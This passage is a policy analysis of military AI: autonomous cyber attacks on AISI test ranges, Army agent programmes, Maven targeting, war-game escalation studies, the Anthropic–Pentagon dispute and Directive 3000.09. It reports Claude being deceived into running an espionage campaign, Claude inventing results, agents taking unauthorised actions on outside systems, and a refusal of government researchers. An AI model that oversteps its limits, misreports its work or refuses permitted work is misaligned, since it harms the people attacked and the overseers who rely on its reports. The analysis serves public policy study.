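A patching system of this type is autonomous but does only one job, even though the model inside it could do thousands. Aguirre defines "narrow" by what developers designed and trained a system to do, so the product might count as narrow but the model would not. A tool-only limit would have to state whether it covers the product or the model. If it covers the model, it would forbid the most successful automated defence so far.

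### Simulated attacks on company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has the best public evidence on attackers. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and lets a model try to take them over without human help. The models' results improved quickly in 2026.

| Range and month | Protection | Model | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
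| The Last Ones, April | Weak, no defenders | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May | The same | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May | The same | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, May | Weak, no defenders | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December | Hardened, automatic protection, no people responding | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
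| Zero Energy, December | The same | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that ran to the end |
| Zero Energy, December | The same | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, was the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected. With ten runs each, the difference between three successes and six could be chance.

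Twelve successes out of 12 are much harder to explain by luck, since they imply a true success rate of at least about 74 per cent. AISI says in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that its staff planted no route through this network and that the models found their own. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models are general products not made for hacking, though AISI tested them with their safeguards against cyber misuse switched off.

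The conditions also favoured the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists a small network with no real users, one important Windows protection turned off, and no security team, human or AI, to respond to alarms. A configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, although Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* notes that they still had no login credentials. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, but he thought the simulated network might be better protected than many real ones.

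GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours in its median run and a little over five in its fastest, and GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours. A security team that noticed the intrusion within an hour or two would have had time to respond, even with people making every decision. The low cost of the attacks is a greater worry than their speed. A median run cost $168, so an attacker could make 100 attempts for less than $17,000, and no team of human hackers works at that price.

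AISI also tracks the length of separate hacking tasks, in expert working time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, as of February 2026, this length had doubled about every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer show where the best models fail. In 2025 AISI found that models anyone can download were six to ten months behind the best models. It has since found a smaller gap, though that comparison predates the jump in spring 2026.

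### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the main case outside the laboratory. The company says it noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and concluded that a group working for the Chinese state had deceived its Claude model about the purpose of the work and used it to attack about 30 organisations. These included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

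Security researchers disputed how much this showed. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender was among those who objected that Anthropic had published no technical evidence that others could check, which reports of this type usually include. Anthropic also benefits from the impression that its model is powerful, and it campaigns for AI regulation. However, Anthropic could read the instructions the attackers gave Claude, which no outsider could. It also reported unflattering findings, including that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, so the attackers had to check its work.

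Even if the estimate is right, an attack that is 80 to 90 per cent automated does not run at machine speed. If people still do a tenth to a fifth of the work and the machine does the rest instantly, the campaign gets at most five to ten times faster, so one that used to take a month would take three to six days. The attackers gained more from being able to go after many targets with few people. A year later, AISI's runs involved no people, but nobody was fighting back on the network they attacked.

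### What armed forces say and buy

American commanders describe their problem mostly in terms of speed. Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who leads the Air Force's cyber command, says AI agents compress work that took attackers months or years into "minutes and seconds", and that defences must move just as fast, according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*. AISI's runs of five hours and more are a better guide to the speed of attacks on hardened networks. Hensley's command has four priorities, which rely little on fast agents: constant monitoring and hardening, protecting the most important systems first, limiting intruders' movement inside American networks, and modern security design with stricter identity checks.

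The Army has gone further with agents. In April 2026 Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington to build them for particular jobs, and by October it had planned a whole cyber protection team of agents, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*. DefenseScoop reported in August that 17 mission elements, including agentic ones, were searching military networks every day. Eubank says that a person still checks all of the agents' work. Ceder also reports his claim that an agent did in two days what had taken a support officer six months. That would be about 90 times faster, but he did not say what the work was or how much of it people had to correct. If the figure is even roughly right, human checking will soon take up most of the time, giving the command a strong reason to check less.

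Through Project Griffin, the Army wants agents that detect malicious activity and respond to it, so that an operator does not have to get to a keyboard at once. It opened the competition for a week in late August, received 108 proposals and planned to award two contracts in October. Pugh told AFCEA, a defence electronics association, that the agents are to respond together with an operator, "or perhaps in the future even autonomously", and that this raised policy and legal questions.

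A separate Army programme, ECHOTRIBBLE, is meant for attack. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) cites documents Biddle obtained that describe agents which navigate an enemy's systems and "neutralize" targets, a term that includes disabling them permanently. The tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", according to the project page quoted in Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). Operators can set in advance what the agents attack and where, and the agents would then report back as little as possible. There is no public sign of a working version, and Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions about preventing unintended damage.

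Eubank's assurance about human checking applies to the command's current work, while ECHOTRIBBLE's documents describe what the command wants. National policy has a similar aim, as Just Security reports that the American cyber strategy promises to adopt agentic AI for network "defense and disruption".

### Must defenders match automated attackers?

The case for autonomous defenders rests on the number of attacks as well as their speed. Pugh says Project Griffin began with the question of how the Army could respond to thousands of autonomous attacks at once. A human team can investigate a few dozen alarms a day. If each attempt costs attackers a few hundred dollars and their agents never tire, a defender who assigns a person to each attempt will run out of people. Proponents also argue that because the attacker's agent changes its plan when something fails, only an agent that can do the same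 will keep up.

Part of this argument is sound, but speed alone doesn't call for an agent. A fixed rule that isolates any machine showing a known sign of intrusion acts in well under a second without any planning, like a gun turret with permission to fire into one sector of the sky. Security products have worked this way for years, and a tool-only limit would let them continue unless it was carelessly worded. But fixed rules fail against behaviour that their writers did not foresee. Zero Energy ran automatic protection of this general type, and both Astra models got past it.

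Much of defence is also slower work than the argument implies. After the Zero Energy result, Haigh advised taking old systems offline, reducing exposure to the internet, fixing flaws quickly and practising recovery, and said none of this was new. Models can help with this work without permission to act. When AISI used several of them to look for weaknesses in its own systems, each found something worth patching. People can review proposed patches in hours, which is fast compared with the 55 days organisations have typically needed. But AISI's models found a way through a hardened network, so hardening cannot replace detection and response.

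The risk of outages is a strong reason to keep fast automation on the lower rungs. A rule that wrongly isolates a single laptop does little damage, but an agent with authority over a whole network could shut down an air defence command post during an attack. An enemy who learned how the agent reacts could try to trigger such a shutdown. In 2026, AI developers' own agents also took unauthorised actions on outside systems, which gives commanders a practical reason to be careful, whatever they think of arms control.

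Escalation is mainly a problem on the top rung. Experts told The Intercept, which published Biddle's article, that the Army's agents might pass through civilian networks, such as a water utility's, to reach their target. A defender's agent that strikes back at the apparent source of an attack could hit the same utility and cross a border without anyone deciding to. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues argue in *The Cyber Defense Review* that the conditions behind such risks reinforce one another, so governments cannot fix them one at a time. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief warns that when AI reacts to AI, the time for diplomacy shrinks from hours to milliseconds. That is overstated for networks, where the measured attacks took hours. But if retaliation took only a second, diplomats would have no chance to influence the decision before the damage was done.

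On the lower rungs, a defender can combine fixed rules that act at once with a general model that investigates alarms and leaves decisions to a person. If the model read all 1,009 alarms in the earlier example, dismissed 95 per cent of the false ones and kept all nine real ones, an analyst would have 59 left to review. That would take about 20 hours of work a day instead of 336. The analyst could then approve an isolation in a minute or two. A tool-only limit could permit this arrangement if it counts an investigation that makes no changes to systems as advice, even though the model carries out many steps by itself. The arrangement fails when many real attacks arrive together or when breakout takes seconds.

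Cyber attack gives armies a stronger reason to reject a tool-only limit than defence does. An agent inside an enemy's network hides by staying silent, like an uncrewed submarine, and may have no connection to its operators. Pre-delegation works for the submarine because ships have recognisable signatures and the vehicle can hold fire if anything unexpected happens. An agent in an unfamiliar network meets something unexpected at nearly every step and would accomplish nothing if it stopped each time. Narrower malicious software has done damage without operators, but only where its makers already knew the target well or did not care what else it hit. An army needs a planner to disable particular systems in networks it has never seen, and it would have to give up that ability under either form of tool-only limit.

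A military that accepted tool-only limits could keep most of its cyber defence, but an outsider would have trouble confirming that it was complying. The model that investigates alarms could also isolate machines, install patches or move into another network if its owner changed its permissions, which takes no more than an afternoon. Army Cyber Command already intends to loosen such permissions. The Vanguard USA quotes Eubank as asking, "How do we incrementally reduce the guardrails over time?"

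## General-purpose AI models in targeting and command

The language models used to detect intruders in a network can also read intelligence reports, compare possible targets and draft orders. Most of the work between photographing a tank and ordering an attack on it consists of reading, checking and writing. Armed forces began automating the targeting process with narrow software that recognised objects in images, but they increasingly use general models for the later steps.

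### From recognising objects to staff work

| Task | What the software does | Would narrow software be enough? | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Marks vehicles, aircraft and buildings in images | Yes | Everything after detection |
| Intelligence fusion | Combines images, radar tracks, intercepts and written reports about the same object | Partly; it can match places and times but struggles with free text | Judge what the evidence means |
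| Target nomination | Proposes and ranks targets | Partly; fixed rules can rank known types | Accept or reject each one |
| Planning | Matches weapons to targets and compares courses of action | Partly; it can optimise a plan once people have set out the options | Choose the plan |
| Staff work by an agent | Gathers information, drafts a plan, checks it against the rules and writes the orders | No | Set the task and check the result |

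Suppose a drone films a truck beside a barn, a radar detects a vehicle leaving the same place an hour later, and an informant mentions a rocket launcher at "the old dairy". Software can connect the first two reports by comparing coordinates and times. Connecting the third requires working out that the barn used to be the dairy, perhaps from a report about something else. A language model can do that, but it can also make a wrong connection and explain it convincingly, which makes the mistake hard to notice.

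The last row describes the largest change to the officer's role. An officer who asks a model one question at a time sees each answer before asking the next. An agent told to delay an enemy division would choose which bridges to strike, look up which sites are off limits, pick the weapons and present a finished plan. The officer would see the plan but might not see that the agent had assumed, five steps earlier, that a bridge carried no civilian traffic.

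Some armed forces already have models that can work as agents. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin treated as undisputed that Anthropic's model Claude can carry out tasks without continuing direction once it has access to tools. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024 and have had a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025.

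### Maven, from sensor to strike

The best-known targeting system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google worked on it but did not renew its contract after thousands of employees protested in 2018. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, now sells the Maven Smart System, whose users include the US military and NATO's operational command. In November 2026 Poland signed a five-year deal for the system, worth about $300 million, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*.

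In outline, a target passes through six steps:

1. Satellites, drones and other sensors send in images and tracks.
2. Recognition software outlines objects of interest on a shared map, which also shows friendly forces and places that nobody may strike.
3. An analyst compares a detection with other intelligence and nominates it as a target.
4. The software suggests which aircraft or artillery unit could attack it.
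5. An officer with the authority to do so approves or rejects the strike, and the order goes to the unit.
6. New images show whether the strike worked.

In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Probasco (2024) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. The corps was aiming for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. In a Bloomberg article from the same year, an officer told Katrina Manson that he could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it.

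The hundredfold saving in staff overstates what the AI contributed, because it compares exercises with a real war two decades earlier, when headquarters also had much worse communications. The other figures leave little time for each decision. At 80 targets an hour, an officer has 45 seconds for each, down from two minutes. At 1,000 decisions an hour, the 20 people in the corps's cell would each have 72 seconds per target, even if they did nothing else.

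Manson reported that Maven correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time, or under 30 per cent in snow, compared with 84 per cent for people. These figures are old and probably no longer describe the software, and they leave out false alarms. If one vehicle in 50 were a tank and Maven wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the others, 62 per cent of its alarms would be wrong even in good weather. An analyst who checks each detection can remove many of these errors, but has less time to do so as the pace rises.

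All of these figures date from 2024 or earlier, when Maven relied mainly on image recognition and a shared workspace. They are good evidence that narrow software saves a headquarters a great deal of labour, but they provide almost no evidence of what a general model adds.

### What is known about the war with Iran

The US military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the war with Iran that began in February 2026, and that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support these operations even after falling out with the company, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported in March that Maven, with Claude built in, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied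 their coordinates and ranked them.

The military said it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about 42 an hour. At the pace Manson described, one officer could have approved them all in 12 or 13 hours. The total is weak evidence of the software's speed, because planners had prepared for the attack in advance. It would be more useful to know how many of the software's proposals officers rejected and how many of the approved ones turned out to be wrong, but neither figure is public.

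### Does a signature make the system a tool?

Maven is a tool by Karnofsky's original test because it leaves the action to the user. It also counts as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, since a person still selects the targets.

Aguirre's test is harder to apply. He would exempt a language model that only answers an analyst's questions from strict liability because it would count as "passive", but he also asks that people not delegate key decisions. If software picks 80 vehicles out of 10,000 for an officer to consider, the officer decides about those 80, and the software has in effect decided about the other 9,920. That might not matter in peacetime paperwork, but in war it can mean that nobody looks at the launcher that destroys a base the next day.

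The officer's signature also provides less protection when the officer has no independent evidence. An officer who sees only the software's summary, without the original image or the informant's report, can check whether the summary is consistent but not whether it is true. Automation bias makes approval even more likely.

Under either kind of tool-only limit, Maven is therefore acceptable when people see the evidence and have time to reject it. But an agent that does the staff work between the question and the signature is both general and autonomous over many steps. A limit that counted the final signature as sufficient direction would permit this agent and almost any other that asks for approval at the end. A stricter limit could let an agent read and draft but require a person's approval before it redirects a drone, changes the target list or sends an order. That would slow headquarters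 much less than a ban on agents.

The revised American targeting doctrine points the other way, since it anticipates AI initiating actions.

### How language models behave in simulated crises

Whether commanders should rely on a model's plans depends on how sensible and consistent its advice is. Researchers have tested this mainly with war games.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in simulations where eight countries, all run by the same model, chose actions over two simulated weeks. All five escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, occasionally as far as nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with more than 100 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts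 agreed on a good deal overall but differed significantly in which actions they chose.

Inconsistency may be a bigger problem for a headquarters than aggression, because a commander can correct for a known bias. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) found that five models gave substantially different answers to the same military crisis, and that small changes in wording could cause this. Two staff officers who worded the same question differently might therefore bring their commander opposite advice.

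In a later study, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 foreign policy scenarios and found that the models differed in how readily they recommended escalation. All of them tended to recommend less escalatory actions for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. An American staff that used such a model to predict an opponent's moves could underestimate how far the opponent would escalate.

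In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever surrendered. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. This matters because deadlines are a main reason militaries use AI.

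The experiments covered only twenty-one games with nothing real at stake, and companies have since released more capable models. No armed force is known to let a language model act as head of state, and a model that handles nuclear bluffing badly might still summarise reports well. The findings are therefore evidence against relying on general models for advice on escalation, but they are much weaker evidence about routine staff work, for which error logs from real headquarters would be more useful.

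### Anthropic's two restrictions

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether a supplier can limit how an armed force uses a general-purpose model. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million, signed in July 2025, and its models ran on classified networks. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

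Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), weapons development.

Anthropic's argument was partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". He said Anthropic had based its proposals on its knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. He repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The company also considered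 the two limits essential to its founding purpose.

The Pentagon said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, but that it did not want a company to make that decision. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also feared that the model might fail during fighting. He said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction. The think tank AFPI, which supported the Pentagon in court, argues that a company may decline the government's business but cannot expect to be embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations".

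The Pentagon had a good point that a commander in the middle of an operation cannot wait for a company to respond. But Anthropic was asking the Pentagon to forgo two uses that the Pentagon said it did not want, and Anthropic's doubts about reliability were reasonable because its engineers knew the product best.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to firms tied to foreign adversaries, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats conflict, because the second treats the company as essential to national security. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products 73 minutes before the deadline. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk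 on 3 March under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
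| Decision | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Bad motive | Required | Not required |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down, with a permanent injunction | Exclusion from Pentagon systems and contract work upheld |

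The judges also disagreed about how much control Anthropic had over its model. Lin found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The Pentagon's usage policy was a "purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

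Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), held that Anthropic manipulates its product by training Claude, before deployment, to refuse some tasks, whatever the motive. RedState reports that he saw "no reason to doubt" that the company's intentions were noble. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

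The evidence for that concern was thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists two incidents that the majority relied on. In one, Claude refused to answer researchers at a government agency. The agency, which Lin identified as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. The other incident concerned an overseas operation, which media reports identified as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had raised questions with a software vendor about the use of Claude. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

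Unpredictability is a better argument for excluding Anthropic. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model, so unpredictability justifies caution with all suppliers rather than excluding one.

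Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. She wrote that Congress had meant the law for dangers such as sabotage by foreign adversaries.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, before the full court had ruled, Morse predicted that it would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He based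 this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour.

Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk, but his reasons had grown broader. He told CNBC that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a description that does not match the two restrictions described in court.

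### Other suppliers and the presidential memorandum

The Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic, and OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the break. Its published terms bar the use of OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. In an internal memo, Amodei called the deal's safety measures "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor, but the clause does have a weakness, because the Pentagon can narrow it by relaxing its own policy.

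In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*. With that many suppliers, a refusal by any one of them matters much less to the Pentagon.

Trump turned the lesson into general policy on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also orders the update of Directive 3000.09, requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can do either of two things to an AI system on which American forces depend:

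- prevent its use, disable it or degrade it
- materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval

As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year.

The first requirement would have changed little for Claude Gov, since Anthropic already had no way to switch it off. It affects suppliers that run models on their own servers, where they can withdraw a model or tighten a safety filter overnight. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* concludes that a company can no longer withdraw a deployed model on its own. The rule makes sense because no army would accept a weapon that its maker could turn off in battle, but it also means that a company that discovers a dangerous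 fault after deployment has to persuade the government before it can act.

It is less clear whether the memorandum forbids usage restrictions themselves. A law firm's analysis published by Mondaq (2026) interprets it as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text does not say this directly. A clause that forbids one use does not let the supplier turn the product off, and a single refusal is hardly a repeated pattern. But the memorandum refers to the capability to "prevent use", and an official could argue that the right to sue over a breach of the clause is such a capability. Few companies with large defence contracts are likely to risk testing that argument.

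### What a supplier's contract can enforce

The case shows several weaknesses of limits that depend on a supplier. One is that the supplier may not know when a customer breaks them. Claude Gov's monitoring software gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. If the Pentagon had used Claude in an autonomous weapon, the company would probably have learned of it from a leak or a contractor, and could have sued only after the operation was over.

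A company can make its limits more effective by training the model to refuse requests that violate them, but under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, that training can itself justify excluding the company. Suppliers therefore have to choose between a limit they cannot enforce and one that may lose them the contract. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the law could now apply to any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's stated needs.

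Anthropic had some bargaining power because its product was good. Hegseth spoke of Claude's "exquisite capabilities", the Pentagon allowed about six months to remove it, and officials discussed cooperation on Anthropic's Mythos model while defending the ban in court. That power lasts only as long as rivals' models are clearly worse. An agreement among all the leading suppliers would be harder to evade, but the Pentagon could still adapt a model that anyone can download, and NSPM-11 expressly directs agencies to use open-source AI.

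Anthropic's restrictions were also much narrower than a tool-only limit. They would have allowed Claude to plan campaigns, nominate targets and break into foreign networks with very little supervision, as long as it did not run a lethal autonomous weapon or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic based the weapons restriction on a judgment that the technology was not yet reliable enough, so it might have dropped that restriction as models improved. The Pentagon still treated both restrictions as intolerable, mainly because a company had set them. That objection would not apply to a law passed by Congress, since "any lawful use" would then exclude whatever Congress had forbidden.

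## United States policy: autonomous weapons allowed after review

If companies cannot limit what the American military does with their AI, the limits have to come from the government. The main limit on weapons that choose their own targets is Directive 3000.09. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023. It requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the military builds and uses them, but it does not forbid any kind of weapon.

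### Two approvals

Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part both times. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. A working group with members from the testing, legal, AI and other offices advises them.

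Formal development of a major weapon begins at Milestone B, when the Pentagon commits itself to engineering a product. For smaller programmes it begins after the preliminary design review. Engineers can therefore build an early prototype without senior approval. Fielding means making a weapon, including a prototype, available for operational use rather than for tests, exercises or experiments. A commander therefore cannot use an unapproved prototype in war, even as an experiment.

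The officials judge designs and plans at the first stage and evidence at the second.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Tests, training and doctrine have demonstrated that they can |
| Time and area | The weapon will finish its attack within the limits its commander intended, or else stop or ask | People monitor changes in the environment, the data and the use that could cause failures |
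| Mistaken attacks | The design and planned use take account of risks to anyone who is not a target | Realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures, show how the weapon performs |
| Correcting errors | Plans for testing exist | Engineers have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Operators | No separate criterion | Trained operators can understand the controls and switch functions off |
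| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the full review |

None of these criteria includes a number. The Department of Defense wants "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected, and wants the risk of unintended attacks reduced to "acceptable levels". It adds that reducing risk to acceptable levels does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

To be 95 per cent sure that a search drone picks a wrong target less than once in 100 attacks, testers would need about 300 attacks in a row without a mistake. For an error rate below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000. At $448 each, the price of the Ukrainian Vyriy drone with its guidance module, 3,000 drones would cost about $1.3 million, which a large programme could afford. It would be harder to stage 3,000 realistic scenes, with decoys, smoke and civilian traffic, before the enemy changed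 its methods.

An approved weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or the expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. A drone approved to attack tanks in a desert would presumably need a new review before it attacked them in towns. It is less clear whether a drone needs one when engineers retrain its recognition software every few weeks, as Ukrainian developers do when the enemy changes its camouflage. Reviewers will always be behind if every retraining counts as substantial, but if none does, the weapon in use may eventually have little in common with the one they approved. Either way, the directive requires testing after such changes, with automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible.

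### Weapons that skip the review

Some weapons within the directive's scope do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only by firing at objects
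- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jammers

The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, weapons that an operator steers all the way, or systems that are not weapons. The rules therefore treat the cases from earlier sections very differently.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strike drone that locks onto a vehicle the pilot marked | No | A person selects the target |
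| Gun turret that shoots down drones over a base by itself | No, if an operator supervises it | Local defence against objects |
| The same turret, set to fire at people | Yes | The exemption covers only objects |
| Search drone like the Russian V2U | Yes | It selects targets, and it attacks rather than defends |
| Uncrewed submarine that chooses targets for its torpedoes | Yes | The same |
| Mine that releases a torpedo, like CAPTOR | No | The directive excludes mines |
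| Orbital interceptor that fires without approval | Probably | Defending a continent is hard to call local defence |
| General cyber agent | No | The directive excludes cyber capabilities |
| Maven, the targeting software | No | It is not itself a weapon |

Weapons on the exempt list still have to pass tests and a legal review. These are the only checks on a counter-drone turret, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's September memorandum speeds them up. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, one of the memorandum's principles is that once one part of the department has cleared a configuration or use, others must draw on its paperwork. That saves time, but a turret tested at a desert base may encounter different air traffic near a city.

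The first exemption depends on what the military intends. Just Security notes that some weapons, such as the Altius drones, are semi-autonomous only because of policy. The directive's text requires a review for any weapon that has both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, but its flow chart exempts a weapon "only intended to be used" as semi-autonomous. Under the flow chart, a drone with a dormant ability to choose targets needs no senior review as long as nobody plans to use that ability. A commander who later wanted to switch it on would need specific approval.

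The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of the vice chairman or any of the under secretaries involved. The separate rules on testing and legal review still apply. The directive does not limit how long a waiver lasts. It also does not define urgent need, so almost any new weapon could qualify during a war with China, for example.

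### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive requires engineers to design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define the phrase. American diplomats told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that the appropriate level depends on the context, and that judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. Pre-delegation can therefore satisfy the rule, for instance if the commander bases a search drone's orders on tests of how often it errs.

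Pentagon officials often describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026, one told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, and War on the Rocks notes that think tanks and world leaders make the same mistake. The senior review exists for weapons that attack without further human input, so it would have little purpose if the directive required a human in the loop.

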